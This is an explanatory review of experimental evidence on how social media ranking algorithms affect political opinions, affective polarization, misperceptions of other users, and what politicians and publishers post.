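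The Republican priorities were issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Higher scores on the index mean more conservative answers. People did not become more attached to a party or colder towards the other one. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are too fixed to change in a few weeks, while opinions about current events are easier to influence.

The changes were mostly among Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views hardly shifted. The sample was too small to compare these groups reliably, but the pattern would make sense if conservative posts mainly persuade people who are already open to them.

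Several of these estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals of 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities, 0.8 to 10.2 for the Trump investigations and 1.8 to 13.0 for Zelensky. An estimate that only just reaches significance is more likely to be too high than too low. The index is firmer evidence because it combines all the questions, which rules out picking only those that happened to move. Its confidence interval is 0.04 to 0.21 SD, and an effect at least as large as the estimate would arise by chance about four times in a thousand.

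### Is the difference between on and off real?

A significant effect in one group and a null result in another do not show that the two effects differ, since switching the algorithm off might have had an effect too small to detect. Gauthier and colleagues formally tested whether the effects differ in their supplementary material, and the main estimates allow a rough check.

The index rose by 0.124 SD when the algorithm was switched on and by 0.017 SD when it was switched off, which is 0.141 SD away from a full reversal. Judging by their P values, the standard error, or typical random error, is about 0.043 SD for the first estimate and 0.023 SD for the second, which gives a combined standard error of √(0.043² + 0.023²), or about 0.049 SD. The discrepancy is 2.9 times that, so it is unlikely to be noise.

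The asymmetry could still come from differences between the people in the two groups. The chronological feed was not the default, so everyone who began on it had chosen it. These users were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics did not change the results. But people who turn an algorithm off may also differ in ways the survey did not measure, such as how much they want to control what they see. The researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the asymmetry.

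The paper's description of the result as an effect of "initial exposure" raises a related problem. The ranked feed had been standard for years, so many people on the chronological feed had probably used the ranked one before and left it. For them, the experiment measured the effect of going back, which may be larger or smaller than the effect on a newcomer.

### How new follows could outlast the algorithm

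Gauthier and colleagues' more specific explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. To investigate, they first compared the content of the two feeds. Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, and a language model classified about 270,000 posts per feed.

Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was almost the same in both (33% and 32%). The ranked feed still contained nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, because the participants were mostly not Republicans. Ranking had a much larger effect on which types of account appeared. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the ranked one, and posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

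The tilt towards conservative content appeared in the feeds of Democrats as well as Republicans and independents. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* reported a similar tilt towards the mainstream right in six of seven countries, based on an earlier Twitter experiment with nearly two million daily users in its control group.

Of the people who began on the chronological feed and switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed a conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who left it off. The increase was clearest for accounts of conservative activists. Among people who began on the ranked feed, switching the algorithm off made no significant difference to whom they followed.

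This could explain the asymmetry. If the algorithm shows someone an activist's posts and they follow the activist, they will still see those posts after going back to the chronological feed. The extension data support this part of the argument. After seven weeks with the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched (margin of error 2.6 to 15.5 points). Someone who had used the algorithm for years would already be following such accounts, so turning it off would change less of what they saw.

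The evidence for the whole chain is weaker. Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed, so a difference of 3.7 points amounts to about ten people. That difference is also smaller than the changes in opinion about Trump and Zelensky, which suggests that most people who changed their minds did so without following a conservative account for the first time. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers inferred that the effect on opinions lasts by comparing two different groups of people.

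A cleaner test would follow people for some months after they stopped using the algorithm. Repeating the experiment on other platforms would also help, since the direction of the effect may be specific to X in 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that X promoted whatever was most engaging, which happened to be conservative. On his account, the same kind of ranking could push opinion the other way elsewhere.

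### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching feeds changes many things at once, including the amount of news, the number of posts from strangers and the share of political posts. To isolate the effect of one kind of post, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved only the posts most likely to make people dislike the other party and otherwise left X's ranking in place (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024, the preprint of an article published in *Science* in 2025).

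In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans used X through a browser extension that could rearrange the ranked feed before they saw it. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and biased treatment of facts. The model labelled posts with at least four of these features hostile. Hostile posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

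The extension left the feed alone for three days and then changed it for seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down in the feeds of about half the participants, who saw 91% fewer such posts. In the other, with 529 people, it added about 11 hostile posts a day to the feeds of about half, which raised their exposure to such posts by 23%. The added posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the reader's politics.

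The researchers surveyed everyone the day after the experiment ended. People who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group (margin of error 0.2 to 4.1), and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Each result is barely statistically significant, but two separate groups moved in the directions the researchers had predicted, so the two results together are much stronger evidence than either alone. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly.

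Adding a few hostile posts had about as large an effect as removing nearly all of them, which is odd. The first few hostile posts of the day may matter most, or one of the estimates may be quite inaccurate. The margins of error are too wide to tell.

Hostile posts also affected people's mood. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer of them reported being about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale, while those who saw more reported being angrier and sadder. These differences did not appear in the final survey, which asked about emotions over the whole week. The changes in feelings towards the other party lasted at least until the next day, but the study cannot establish how much longer.

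Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. The time they spent on the site and how often they liked and reposted also didn't change significantly. The main limitation is that the researchers excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political, about a quarter of the people they screened. Rearranging political posts could hardly have affected those users.

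### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X, and ran it from September 2024 to February 2025. They chose two of the rankings themselves and the other three through a competition among researchers. A control group of 2,729 people kept the platforms' own rankings, and the other 6,657 received one of five alternatives, listed here with their estimated effects on an index of affective polarization:

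- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that software rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning (−0.015 SD).
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity (−0.042 SD).
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative expressing support for a Democrat (−0.020 SD).
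- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both the average Democrat and the average Republican to value (−0.011 SD).
- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied political leanings, up to about 15% of the feed (−0.044 SD).

Only *Add News* and the version that moved toxic posts down had significant effects on their own. But all five estimates were negative, and the researchers had planned in advance to pool them. The pooled estimate was a 0.027 SD reduction in the index, with a standard error of 0.012.

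The index averages feeling thermometer ratings with answers about how comfortable people would be with friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties shrank by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40. The margin of error runs from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1, so the result just misses the usual threshold for significance. People felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, in about equal measure. Warmth towards the other party therefore probably rose by less than the two degrees Piccardi and colleagues found.

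The researchers detected no effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence and beliefs about the other side's support for violence. Even *Add News* did not improve people's knowledge of the news. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The polarization result is not secure, given the number of outcomes tested. A strict correction for eight survey measures would require a P value below about 0.006, and the P value for polarization is around 0.02.

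With the new rankings, participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD), mainly because of *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. The researchers suggest that news can be upsetting and that both rankings added posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow. Time spent on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes, or about a tenth. So a company would not necessarily lose its audience by ranking posts this way.

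The experiment changed only a small part of participants' media diet. The extension worked only on desktop computers, where participants spent less than nine minutes a day on the three sites combined. They still had the ordinary feeds on their phones. The new rankings had been running for only three or four months by the final survey, since some of them started in October. Only 53% of participants answered either of the follow-up surveys, although the response rate did not differ between the groups.

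This table puts the main results side by side:

| | Gauthier and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues | Stray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Summer 2023 | Summer 2024 | September 2024 to February 2025 |
| Users | 4,965 | 1,256 | 9,386 |
| Platforms | X | X | Facebook, Reddit, X |
| Change | Algorithm on or off | Hostile posts moved down or added | Five alternative rankings |
| Length | Seven weeks | Ten days, seven with a changed feed | Six months |
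| Feelings about the parties | No detectable change | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 colder with more | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller; index down 0.03 SD |
| Other attitudes | 0.12 SD more conservative with the algorithm on; no change with it off | Less anger and sadness while scrolling with fewer hostile posts, more with more | More general trust; no change in empathy or support for violence |
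| Use of the platform | More engagement with the algorithm on | No detectable change | Less time on Facebook and Reddit, more on X |

### Is 1.5 degrees a lot?

Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5-degree effect as reversing about two and a half years of the rise. Piccardi and colleagues similarly equate their effects to three years or more.

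How many years of rising polarization the fall reverses depends on the units. Allcott's team, in the study that paid people to leave Facebook, estimated that polarization had risen by 0.021 SD a year. At that rate, a fall of 0.027 SD on the polarization index reverses only about 1.3 years of the rise.

Expressing effects in years of polarization also makes almost any detectable effect sound impressive, because the yearly rise is tiny compared with the differences between people. In this sample, the gap in warmth had a standard deviation of 35 degrees, so the yearly rise of 0.6 degrees is less than 0.02 SD. The smallest thermometer effect that could have been significant was about 1.5 degrees, or two and a half years of polarization. With the same margin of error, the true effect could be anything from a five-year reversal to a slight increase.

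Stray and colleagues think that users had largely adjusted to the new rankings by the end of the study, so the effect would probably last as long as the rankings did but be a one-off drop rather than a change in the trend. If the long-run rise then continued at the same pace, the gap would return to its starting point in two and a half years.

Finally, the comparison does not show that ranking caused two and a half years' worth of the rise. *Add News* may have worked because balanced news calms people down, whatever had made them hostile. To find out how much polarization the platforms' own ranking causes, researchers have to compare feeds with and without it. Gauthier and colleagues did this and found no effect on affective polarization.

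A more useful comparison is with other attempts to reduce hostility between the parties, which lowered it by 5.4 degrees on average in a review cited by Stray and colleagues. Most of those attempts were single sessions, and it is doubtful that their effects lasted, whereas a platform could apply a new ranking to all its users indefinitely.

### How the results fit with the null results of 2020

The newer findings mostly agree with the Meta studies. When people switched the algorithm off, neither team detected any effect on political attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more from seeing fewer like-minded posts, but not an effect as small as the 0.03 SD that Stray and colleagues found. The best estimate for five weeks away from Facebook was also a fall of about 0.03 SD in affective polarization.

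The results on affective polarization can also be reconciled. Piccardi's team removed 91% of hostile posts and warmed people by about two degrees. Moving from a ranked to a chronological feed removes far fewer. In Milli's audit of Twitter, the share of political tweets that were hostile to the other side was about a sixth lower in the chronological feed. If the effect were proportional to the reduction in hostile posts, that would warm people by only 0.4 degrees, which Gauthier and colleagues could not have detected. The effect may not be proportional, though, given how much difference 11 extra posts a day seemed to make.

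The Meta studies have no counterpart to the change in opinions when people switched X's algorithm on. Philine Widmer, one of Gauthier's co-authors, pointed out in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that earlier work "had only tested one direction". If following new accounts makes the algorithm's influence last, the Meta experiments could have found no effect even if Facebook's ranking had shifted people's opinions years before. Gauthier and colleagues add that leaving a platform cuts people off from the accounts they follow, which may be why deactivation appears to have political effects when a change of feed does not. The evidence for this is weak, because the political effects of deactivation in 2020 were small and mostly not significant.

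The platforms also differ. Nearly half the posts in X's chronological feeds were political, while politics made up about 7% of what a typical American saw on Facebook in 2020, so a ranking that skews political content can affect far more of the feed on X. Facebook's ranking also seems to have favoured liberal news, so even if switching it on changed people's views, it might not have moved them to the right. Until someone tests that on Facebook, the null results of 2020 are compatible both with lasting effects from earlier exposure to the ranking and with no effect at all.

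In all these experiments, nearly everyone else kept the ordinary feed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) instead estimates how a whole political debate would change under a chronological feed. It estimates that users would engage less overall but spread their attention more evenly across the prominent accounts they already follow, and that the debate would become less segregated. These changes were calculated rather than observed, and they concern who engages with whom, which can change without any change in how users feel about the other party.

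## Do feeds give people a false picture of one another?

A feed can distort public life without changing anyone's own opinions. If the people who post are angrier than the people who don't, readers may come to believe the public is angrier than it is. In the experiments on Facebook and X, participants mostly answered questions about themselves, so the results would not have revealed most mistaken beliefs about other people.

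In a 2024 review of the evidence, the psychologists Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel compared social media to a funhouse mirror. Van Bavel told PBS in October 2024 that users see post after post from the extremes and mistake them for average opinion (Yang, Young and Vela, *How a small but vocal minority of social media users distort reality*). The result is false polarization, the belief that people are more extreme than they are.

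### Who posts, and what ranking does with it

Most people post little or nothing about politics. Just before the 2020 election, 70% of American social media users told the Pew Research Center that they never or rarely posted about political or social issues, and only 9% did so often, according to AEI's *The Twitter Electorate Isn't the Real Electors*. Twitter was more lopsided still. Roughly 10% of users produced 97% of political tweets, Van Bavel (2025) wrote in *Are a few people ruining the internet for the rest of us?*

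People who post often about politics tend to be more partisan than other users. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, compared two nationally representative surveys of Americans. On both Facebook and Twitter, the more people differed in how warmly they rated the two parties, the more often they posted about politics. Political posting fell between 2020 and 2024, but its link with this gap in ratings grew stronger, especially on Twitter (by then X).

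Posts can also give a misleading idea of who uses a platform. When Törnberg weighted Twitter's users by how often they said they posted, Democratic voters led Republican ones by about 45 percentage points in 2020, but Republicans were slightly ahead in 2024, a swing of about 50 points. Yet Democrats still slightly outnumbered Republicans among the site's users in 2024.

Ranking then favours posts that draw a reaction. William Brady, a psychologist at Northwestern University, argues in Scientific American's *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other* that people evolved to pay attention to moral violations because punishing them helped communities cooperate. An algorithm that amplifies whatever gets attention therefore fills feeds with moral conflict.

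A simplified example with 1,000 users shows how these filters combine. Thirty of the users (3%) are hostile and write only hostile posts, and no one else writes hostile posts.

| Situation | Hostile posts | Other posts | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone posts once | 30 | 970 | 3% |
| Only a fifth of each group posts | 6 | 194 | 3% |
| All 30 hostile users post four times, and 170 others post twice | 120 | 340 | 26% |
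| Ranking also shows each hostile post 40% more often | 168 (weighted) | 340 | 33% |

Silence alone does not distort the picture if hostile and friendly people are equally likely to stay silent. Hostile users' share of posts in the feed jumps when all of them post, and post more often than others. Ranking then raises that share from 26% to 33%. A reader who assumed that every post came from a different, typical person would think that one user in three was hostile, when only about one in 33 is.

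The posting rates are invented, but the boost from ranking is realistic. A 40% boost would produce the difference in hostile political tweets that Milli's team found between Twitter's two feeds. If everyone posted equally often, the same boost would raise the hostile share from 3% to only about 4%.

### How far off are people's guesses?

The 3% and the third in this example come from an earlier study of Reddit, which found that 3.1% of active accounts posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months, and that these accounts wrote 33% of all comments on the site. The 33% includes their harmless comments. Counting every account with at least one severely toxic comment also tends to pick out heavy users, because people who comment thousands of times have more chances to write one.

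*Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which 1,090 Americans were told about the Reddit research and asked to guess the share of toxic accounts. The average guess was about 41%. In one study, 185 participants first sorted sample comments into toxic and non-toxic, and did it well, but all except eight still overestimated the share of toxic accounts.

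The size of participants' overestimate depends on how toxicity is defined. The Reddit study counted a comment as toxic if software predicted that nine in ten people would find it toxic. If five in ten is enough, 33% of accounts qualify and the average guess is only 8 percentage points too high. Participants overestimated at every threshold the researchers tried, but the thirteenfold error in the main result appears only at the strictest one.

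These guesses may also not reflect what people had seen in their feeds. In the first study, participants guessed on average that 38% of Reddit accounts had posted toxic comments (the measured figure was 3%), that those accounts wrote 38% of all comments (33%), and that 37% of Facebook users had shared ten or more false news articles (under 0.5%). The average guesses were almost the same for three very different quantities, which suggests that they came partly from people who didn't know the answer. Lee and colleagues themselves cite research showing that people hedge towards the middle when they estimate proportions, and so overestimate small groups of all kinds.

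People also misread individual posts. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, Luo and colleagues messaged Twitter users soon after they had tweeted about politics and asked how outraged they had felt. Other people then judged the users' emotions from the tweets. PsyPost's *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets* (2023) reports 333 users and 650 observers. The observers overestimated outrage but not happiness, and those who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated outrage more.

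In further experiments, Brady's team showed some people feeds of tweets whose outrage observers had greatly overestimated, and others feeds of tweets whose outrage observers had overestimated only a little. The first group judged the whole network to be more outraged and more ideologically extreme, and its members colder towards the other party. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a data-processing error had duplicated observations in three of the five studies, but the results held after the error was corrected.

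Deciding what counts as a mistake is a harder problem. If people write more angrily than they feel, observers who overestimate their anger may still be reading the words correctly. Brady thinks such exaggeration cannot explain the whole effect, but acknowledges that the study was not designed to separate exaggeration by writers from misreading by observers.

### How much of the error comes from ranking?

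Brady has since tested ranking directly on Bluesky, a platform that lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), his team randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of the most extreme users.

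On Bluesky, the engagement-based feed contained more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one. The largest increases were about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). People with the engagement-based feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, which is good evidence that ranking contributes to false polarization. Bluesky's users lean left, though, so the size of the effect may differ on other platforms.

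On toxic language, the error ran the other way. People with the engagement-based feed thought others found toxic posts less acceptable than they really did. Brady suspects that this is because such posts attract angry replies, which look like disapproval. (The university's press release quotes him describing the error in the opposite direction, but it also calls the result unexpected, which fits Kellogg Insight's version better.)

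*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments in which 7,295 people used simulated feeds. Engagement-based ranking led them to overestimate how normal it was to post partisan, moral and emotional content. This is compatible with the Bluesky result, since people can believe both that hostility is common and that most others dislike it. The experiments also tested a bridging algorithm, designed to promote posts that appeal across groups. It reduced the amount of partisan, moral and emotional content but led people to underestimate how normal it was to post some of it, so a calmer feed can also give a false picture.

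These experiments measure what ranking adds to a feed that very active users already dominate. Even a chronological feed can make a rare opinion look common if popular accounts hold it. *The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks* traces this effect to the structure of the network. Suppose a site has 100 users, three of whom are celebrities, and each of the other 97 follows all three celebrities and one friend. If only the celebrities hold an opinion, it belongs to 3% of users but to three of the four accounts that each of the other 97 follows.

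Rohin Shah found the popular arguments against recommendation systems unconvincing. He was more persuaded by an explanation that doesn't depend on ranking. He suggested that people now see examples of the other side's bad behaviour selected from hundreds of millions of people instead of thousands, and that their intuitions are not calibrated for this. If one person in a million does something outrageous in a given week, a town of 5,000 produces an example about once every four years, while a country of 300 million produces 300 a week, enough to fill a feed even if behaviour has not changed.

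Shah attributed the problem to wider reach and more recording of bad behaviour, and said he would want to examine the story much more closely before building a career on it. GZERO Media's *Social media warped my perception of reality* fits his account. Its writer saw a run of posts about aggressive baseball fans and took them as evidence that political anger was spilling into sport, when games had become safer. Ranking may still matter, because it helps decide which of the 300 incidents everyone sees.

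News coverage probably adds to the error, because journalists often report large numbers without context. For example, Russian trolls' posts reached up to 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election but made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Public Discourse Gets Wrong About Social Media Misinformation*. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that commentators overstate both how much harmful content the average person sees and how far algorithms are responsible. Coverage can also mislead people who don't use the platforms, a concern raised in *The Tip of the Iceberg*, by Oswald, Schulz and colleagues, and described in Prithvi Iyer's *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (2025).

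People also misjudge one another offline, so such errors don't require a feed. Most Americans in one study preferred a foreign policy of working with other countries, but many wrongly believed that the majority wanted to act alone, according to *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes*. *The Impact of Response Instruction and Target Group on the BIAS Map* describes a common tendency to overestimate how widely others accept prejudice, and *(Mis)estimation of the modal number of desired sexual partners* notes that students consistently overestimate their peers' binge drinking. These examples concern compatriots and peers rather than political opponents.

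Ranking therefore seems to enlarge an error that would exist without it, but the concentration of posting probably accounts for more of that error. The evidence for this comparison is indirect. Lee and colleagues found no significant link between people's errors and the time they spent on Reddit or on social media in general. That finding is evidence against feeds being the main cause, but the sample was only 295 people, and Brady's team did find a link between political use of social media and misreading outrage. Lee and colleagues also say researchers still need to compare errors about online conduct with errors about offline conduct.

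The causes are also hard to separate because a hostile feed may influence who posts. In a Reddit field experiment described in Max Planck Society's *Online discussions*, people who were already active commented more when they saw the environment as heated. If ranking makes a discussion look more heated, it could make those users more dominant.

### Does correcting the error change attitudes?

Correcting people's misperceptions changes some of their beliefs, at least for a while. In their third study, Lee and colleagues had some of their 611 participants guess the share of toxic Reddit accounts, then read the real figure and a short text explaining that most people never share toxic content. The others read about how Reddit began. Those who read the correction were in a better mood and less likely to think that Americans' moral character was declining. They also judged more accurately how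 much other people wanted to see harmful content.

Participants' cynicism and general trust in others did not change. The result for moral decline is fairly weak (P = 0.02, with several outcomes tested), and the better mood may simply be a response to good news. The study did not measure whether participants felt warmer towards the other party.

Research on other subjects suggests that correcting these misperceptions would have only small effects on behaviour. The review *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* reports small effects from campaigns about alcohol, smoking and sex that told people what others really do or approve of. Some students drank less harmfully after learning how much their peers actually drank, but at least one attempt to replicate this failed.

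Changing what people see may work better than telling them that it is unrepresentative. Van Bavel and his colleagues paid people a few dollars to unfollow some of the most partisan accounts on X. He reports that hostility towards the other party fell by 23%, with effects lasting up to 11 months, and that most participants chose not to follow the accounts again. But people who unfollow these accounts also see fewer insults, so the improvement may not come from a more accurate picture of the other side. The re-ranking experiment by Stray's team slightly reduced affective polarization but did not detectably change beliefs about the other side's support for violence.

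Another option is to get quieter people to post. In the Reddit experiment, paying participants $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment increased participation but only moderately reduced the dominance of the most active users. Oswald and colleagues suggest the cheaper measure of showing how many people viewed a post as well as how many shared it. A reader who learned that 50,000 people had seen an angry post and 200 had shared it would know how many had not shared it, though not what they thought.

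## Has ranking changed what politicians, publishers and creators put out?

The experiments on readers' feeds could not measure how people change what they post because of what ranking rewards. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that these changes gradually alter the information available to everyone, so the risks to public debate could be serious even if findings about short-term persuasion are mixed. His article is a commentary, so the evidence has to come from other work.

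### How the supply effect works

Suppose a political party posts ten times a week, and five of the posts attack its opponents. The ranking system shows each attack to twice as many followers as an ordinary post. Attacks then make up 67% of the party's posts that followers see in a ranked feed, and 50% in a chronological feed. The party's staff notice that the attacks do better and start writing eight a week, while still posting ten times in total. Attacks now make up 89% of the party's posts in the ranked feed and 80% in the chronological one.

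An experiment at that point would compare 89% with 80% and measure an effect of nine percentage points. The full effect is 39 points, because everyone would have seen 50% without ranking. Before the party adapted, the same experiment would have measured an effect of 17 points. The measured effect shrinks as the party adapts because fewer ordinary posts remain for the algorithm to push down.

The political scientist Kevin Munger thinks the largest effect of social media, by far, is how audience feedback influences producers, and that looking for effects on individual users is a habit left over from the age of broadcasting. He may be right, but he bases this on his own model of supply and demand, not on a measurement of the two effects.

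Ranking can change what politicians, publishers and creators put out only if it changes which posts succeed and they notice and respond. There is good causal evidence for the first condition. In *The effects of algorithmic content selection on user engagement with news* (Jönköping University, 2024), Dujeancourt and Garz studied German newspapers' tweets around Twitter's switch to a ranked timeline in 2016, using the same papers' Facebook posts as a comparison. Within 30 days, likes rose by 20% and retweets by 15%, and engagement rose more for sensationalist stories than for quality ones.

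Posters can learn what works from their own figures, and sometimes the platform tells them directly. Facebook's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) advised publishers to avoid headlines that exaggerate or withhold information, and warned that pages relying on such headlines would lose distribution. It is harder to show that posters then change what they write.

### Facebook's 2018 change

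In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would redesign its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He said that passively consuming content was bad for people's well-being. Drawing on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Wall Street Journal, 2021) that the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and it feared that users might eventually leave.

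Facebook's internal point system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

With these weights, people arguing in the comments could easily add more to a post's score than people liking it. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" received 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment counted as significant, together they would have scored as much as 480,000 likes before the multipliers.

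BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, cited this post in an email to Facebook in autumn 2018. He complained that divisive material was spreading while videos and articles about self-care and animals struggled, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had a commercial reason to complain, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own researchers also found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism.

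An internal Facebook report from April 2019 described what European parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid them but "you use what works". According to the documents, some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

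The company's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but he was answering a much bigger claim than the one in the documents. Facebook could have made Poland's parties nastier without creating the country's divisions. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, addressed the complaint more directly when he said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way.

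In the spring of 2020, Facebook reduced the boost it gave to civic and health posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend this change to other subjects if it significantly reduced interactions. By October 2020 the company had also cut the weight of the angry emoji from five points to zero, according to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021).

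### Did the parties' posts become more negative?

For the same report, the analytics company Sotrender examined public posts by Poland's main parties. After 2018, negative posts became more likely to attract many shares, as the parties had said. But the opposition party Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing party, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018.

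This does not refute the internal report, which did not name the party that went 80% negative. Parties can also run their attacks through unofficial pages, which Sotrender did not count. Still, the Polish data are stronger evidence of a change in what was rewarded than of a change in what the parties posted.

Ranking could also change what politicians put out overall, even if no party changes its style, by helping parties that already write emotional posts. Poland's far-right Confederation, founded in late 2018, had 664,000 Facebook followers by 2021, more than any other Polish party, although it held only 11 seats in parliament. The head of its social media team called Facebook's system a "hate algorithm" but thought the party owed about 70% of its success to the platform. Its unusually young supporters may have helped too.

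Evidence from the rest of Europe suggests that few parties went as far as the Polish one claimed it had. Baranowski, Ceron and colleagues (2022) coded 8,153 Facebook posts by parties in twelve countries during the 2019 European election. Negative posts were less common than positive and neutral ones, although people shared them more. Holtz-Bacha and Johansson (2022), in *Attacking Each Other, Attacking Europe*, counted 14% of campaign messages as negative, a smaller share than in 2014. That figure covers campaign messages in general, and the trend on Facebook may have been different.

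The 2018 change may have affected non-political pages more than political ones. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) analysed 193 million posts from a sample of the pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. In the first year after the change, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher than expected from earlier trends. The number of political posts barely changed, so the share rose because there were fewer non-political posts. If politics would otherwise have made up 18% of posts, for example, a 15.5% increase would bring it to about 21%, which would require non-political posts to fall by roughly a sixth.

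Zaman and his co-authors interpret this as Facebook filtering non-political posts out of people's feeds, but they measured what pages published, not what feeds showed. A more natural reading is that pages about hobbies and entertainment posted less once fewer people saw their posts. The causal evidence is only moderate, because the new ranking applied to every page, so anything else that made pages post less in 2018 would look like an effect of the change.

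### What politicians learn from likes

In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) scored 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress wrote between 2009 and 2019, using software that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text rude or disrespectful. The average score rose from 11.8 to 14.5 out of 100, an increase of 23%. Individual politicians became ruder over time, so ruder newcomers explain only part of the rise.

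Uncivil tweets received more likes and retweets. When a politician's uncivil tweets did especially well, that politician tended to be more uncivil afterwards. The researchers think politicians were learning from the response, but their evidence is correlational. A long controversy could make someone's tweets both ruder and more popular for several weeks, which would be hard to distinguish from learning.

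Even if politicians were learning, ranking may not have been the cause. Twitter's timeline was chronological for the first seven of the study's eleven years, and like and retweet counts were visible throughout. The study is therefore evidence about the platform's feedback, which ranking may have strengthened after 2016.

Politicians elsewhere show a similar correlation. *Feedback dynamics in Politics* (Formentin, 2025) analysed over 1.5 million tweets posted in 2021 by members of parliament in Britain, Spain and Greece, and found that engagement with positive and negative messages predicted the tone of later ones. The link was stronger for negative messages among opposition members and for positive messages among members of the government.

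Feedback can also encourage contact between parties. *From Attention to Dialogue* (2026) reports that Republican legislators became 2.2% more likely to retweet Democrats after their earlier cross-party retweets attracted more engagement. So politicians seem to repeat the kinds of posts that get a response, whether or not those posts are hostile.

Likes are a poor guide for politicians to what the public wants, however. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* examined 6,135 tweets by US senators. Tweets that dismissed opponents received more likes and retweets than those that engaged with them constructively, but a wider sample of 856 American adults, if anything, preferred the constructive ones.

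*The Politics Attention Makes* (2026) found that engagement on X and Bluesky rose with toxicity up to a moderate level and then declined. The most successful 1% of posts on X had a median toxicity of 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.065 for all posts. Someone seeking more engagement would do better with mild antagonism than with abuse.

### How newspapers responded to ranking changes

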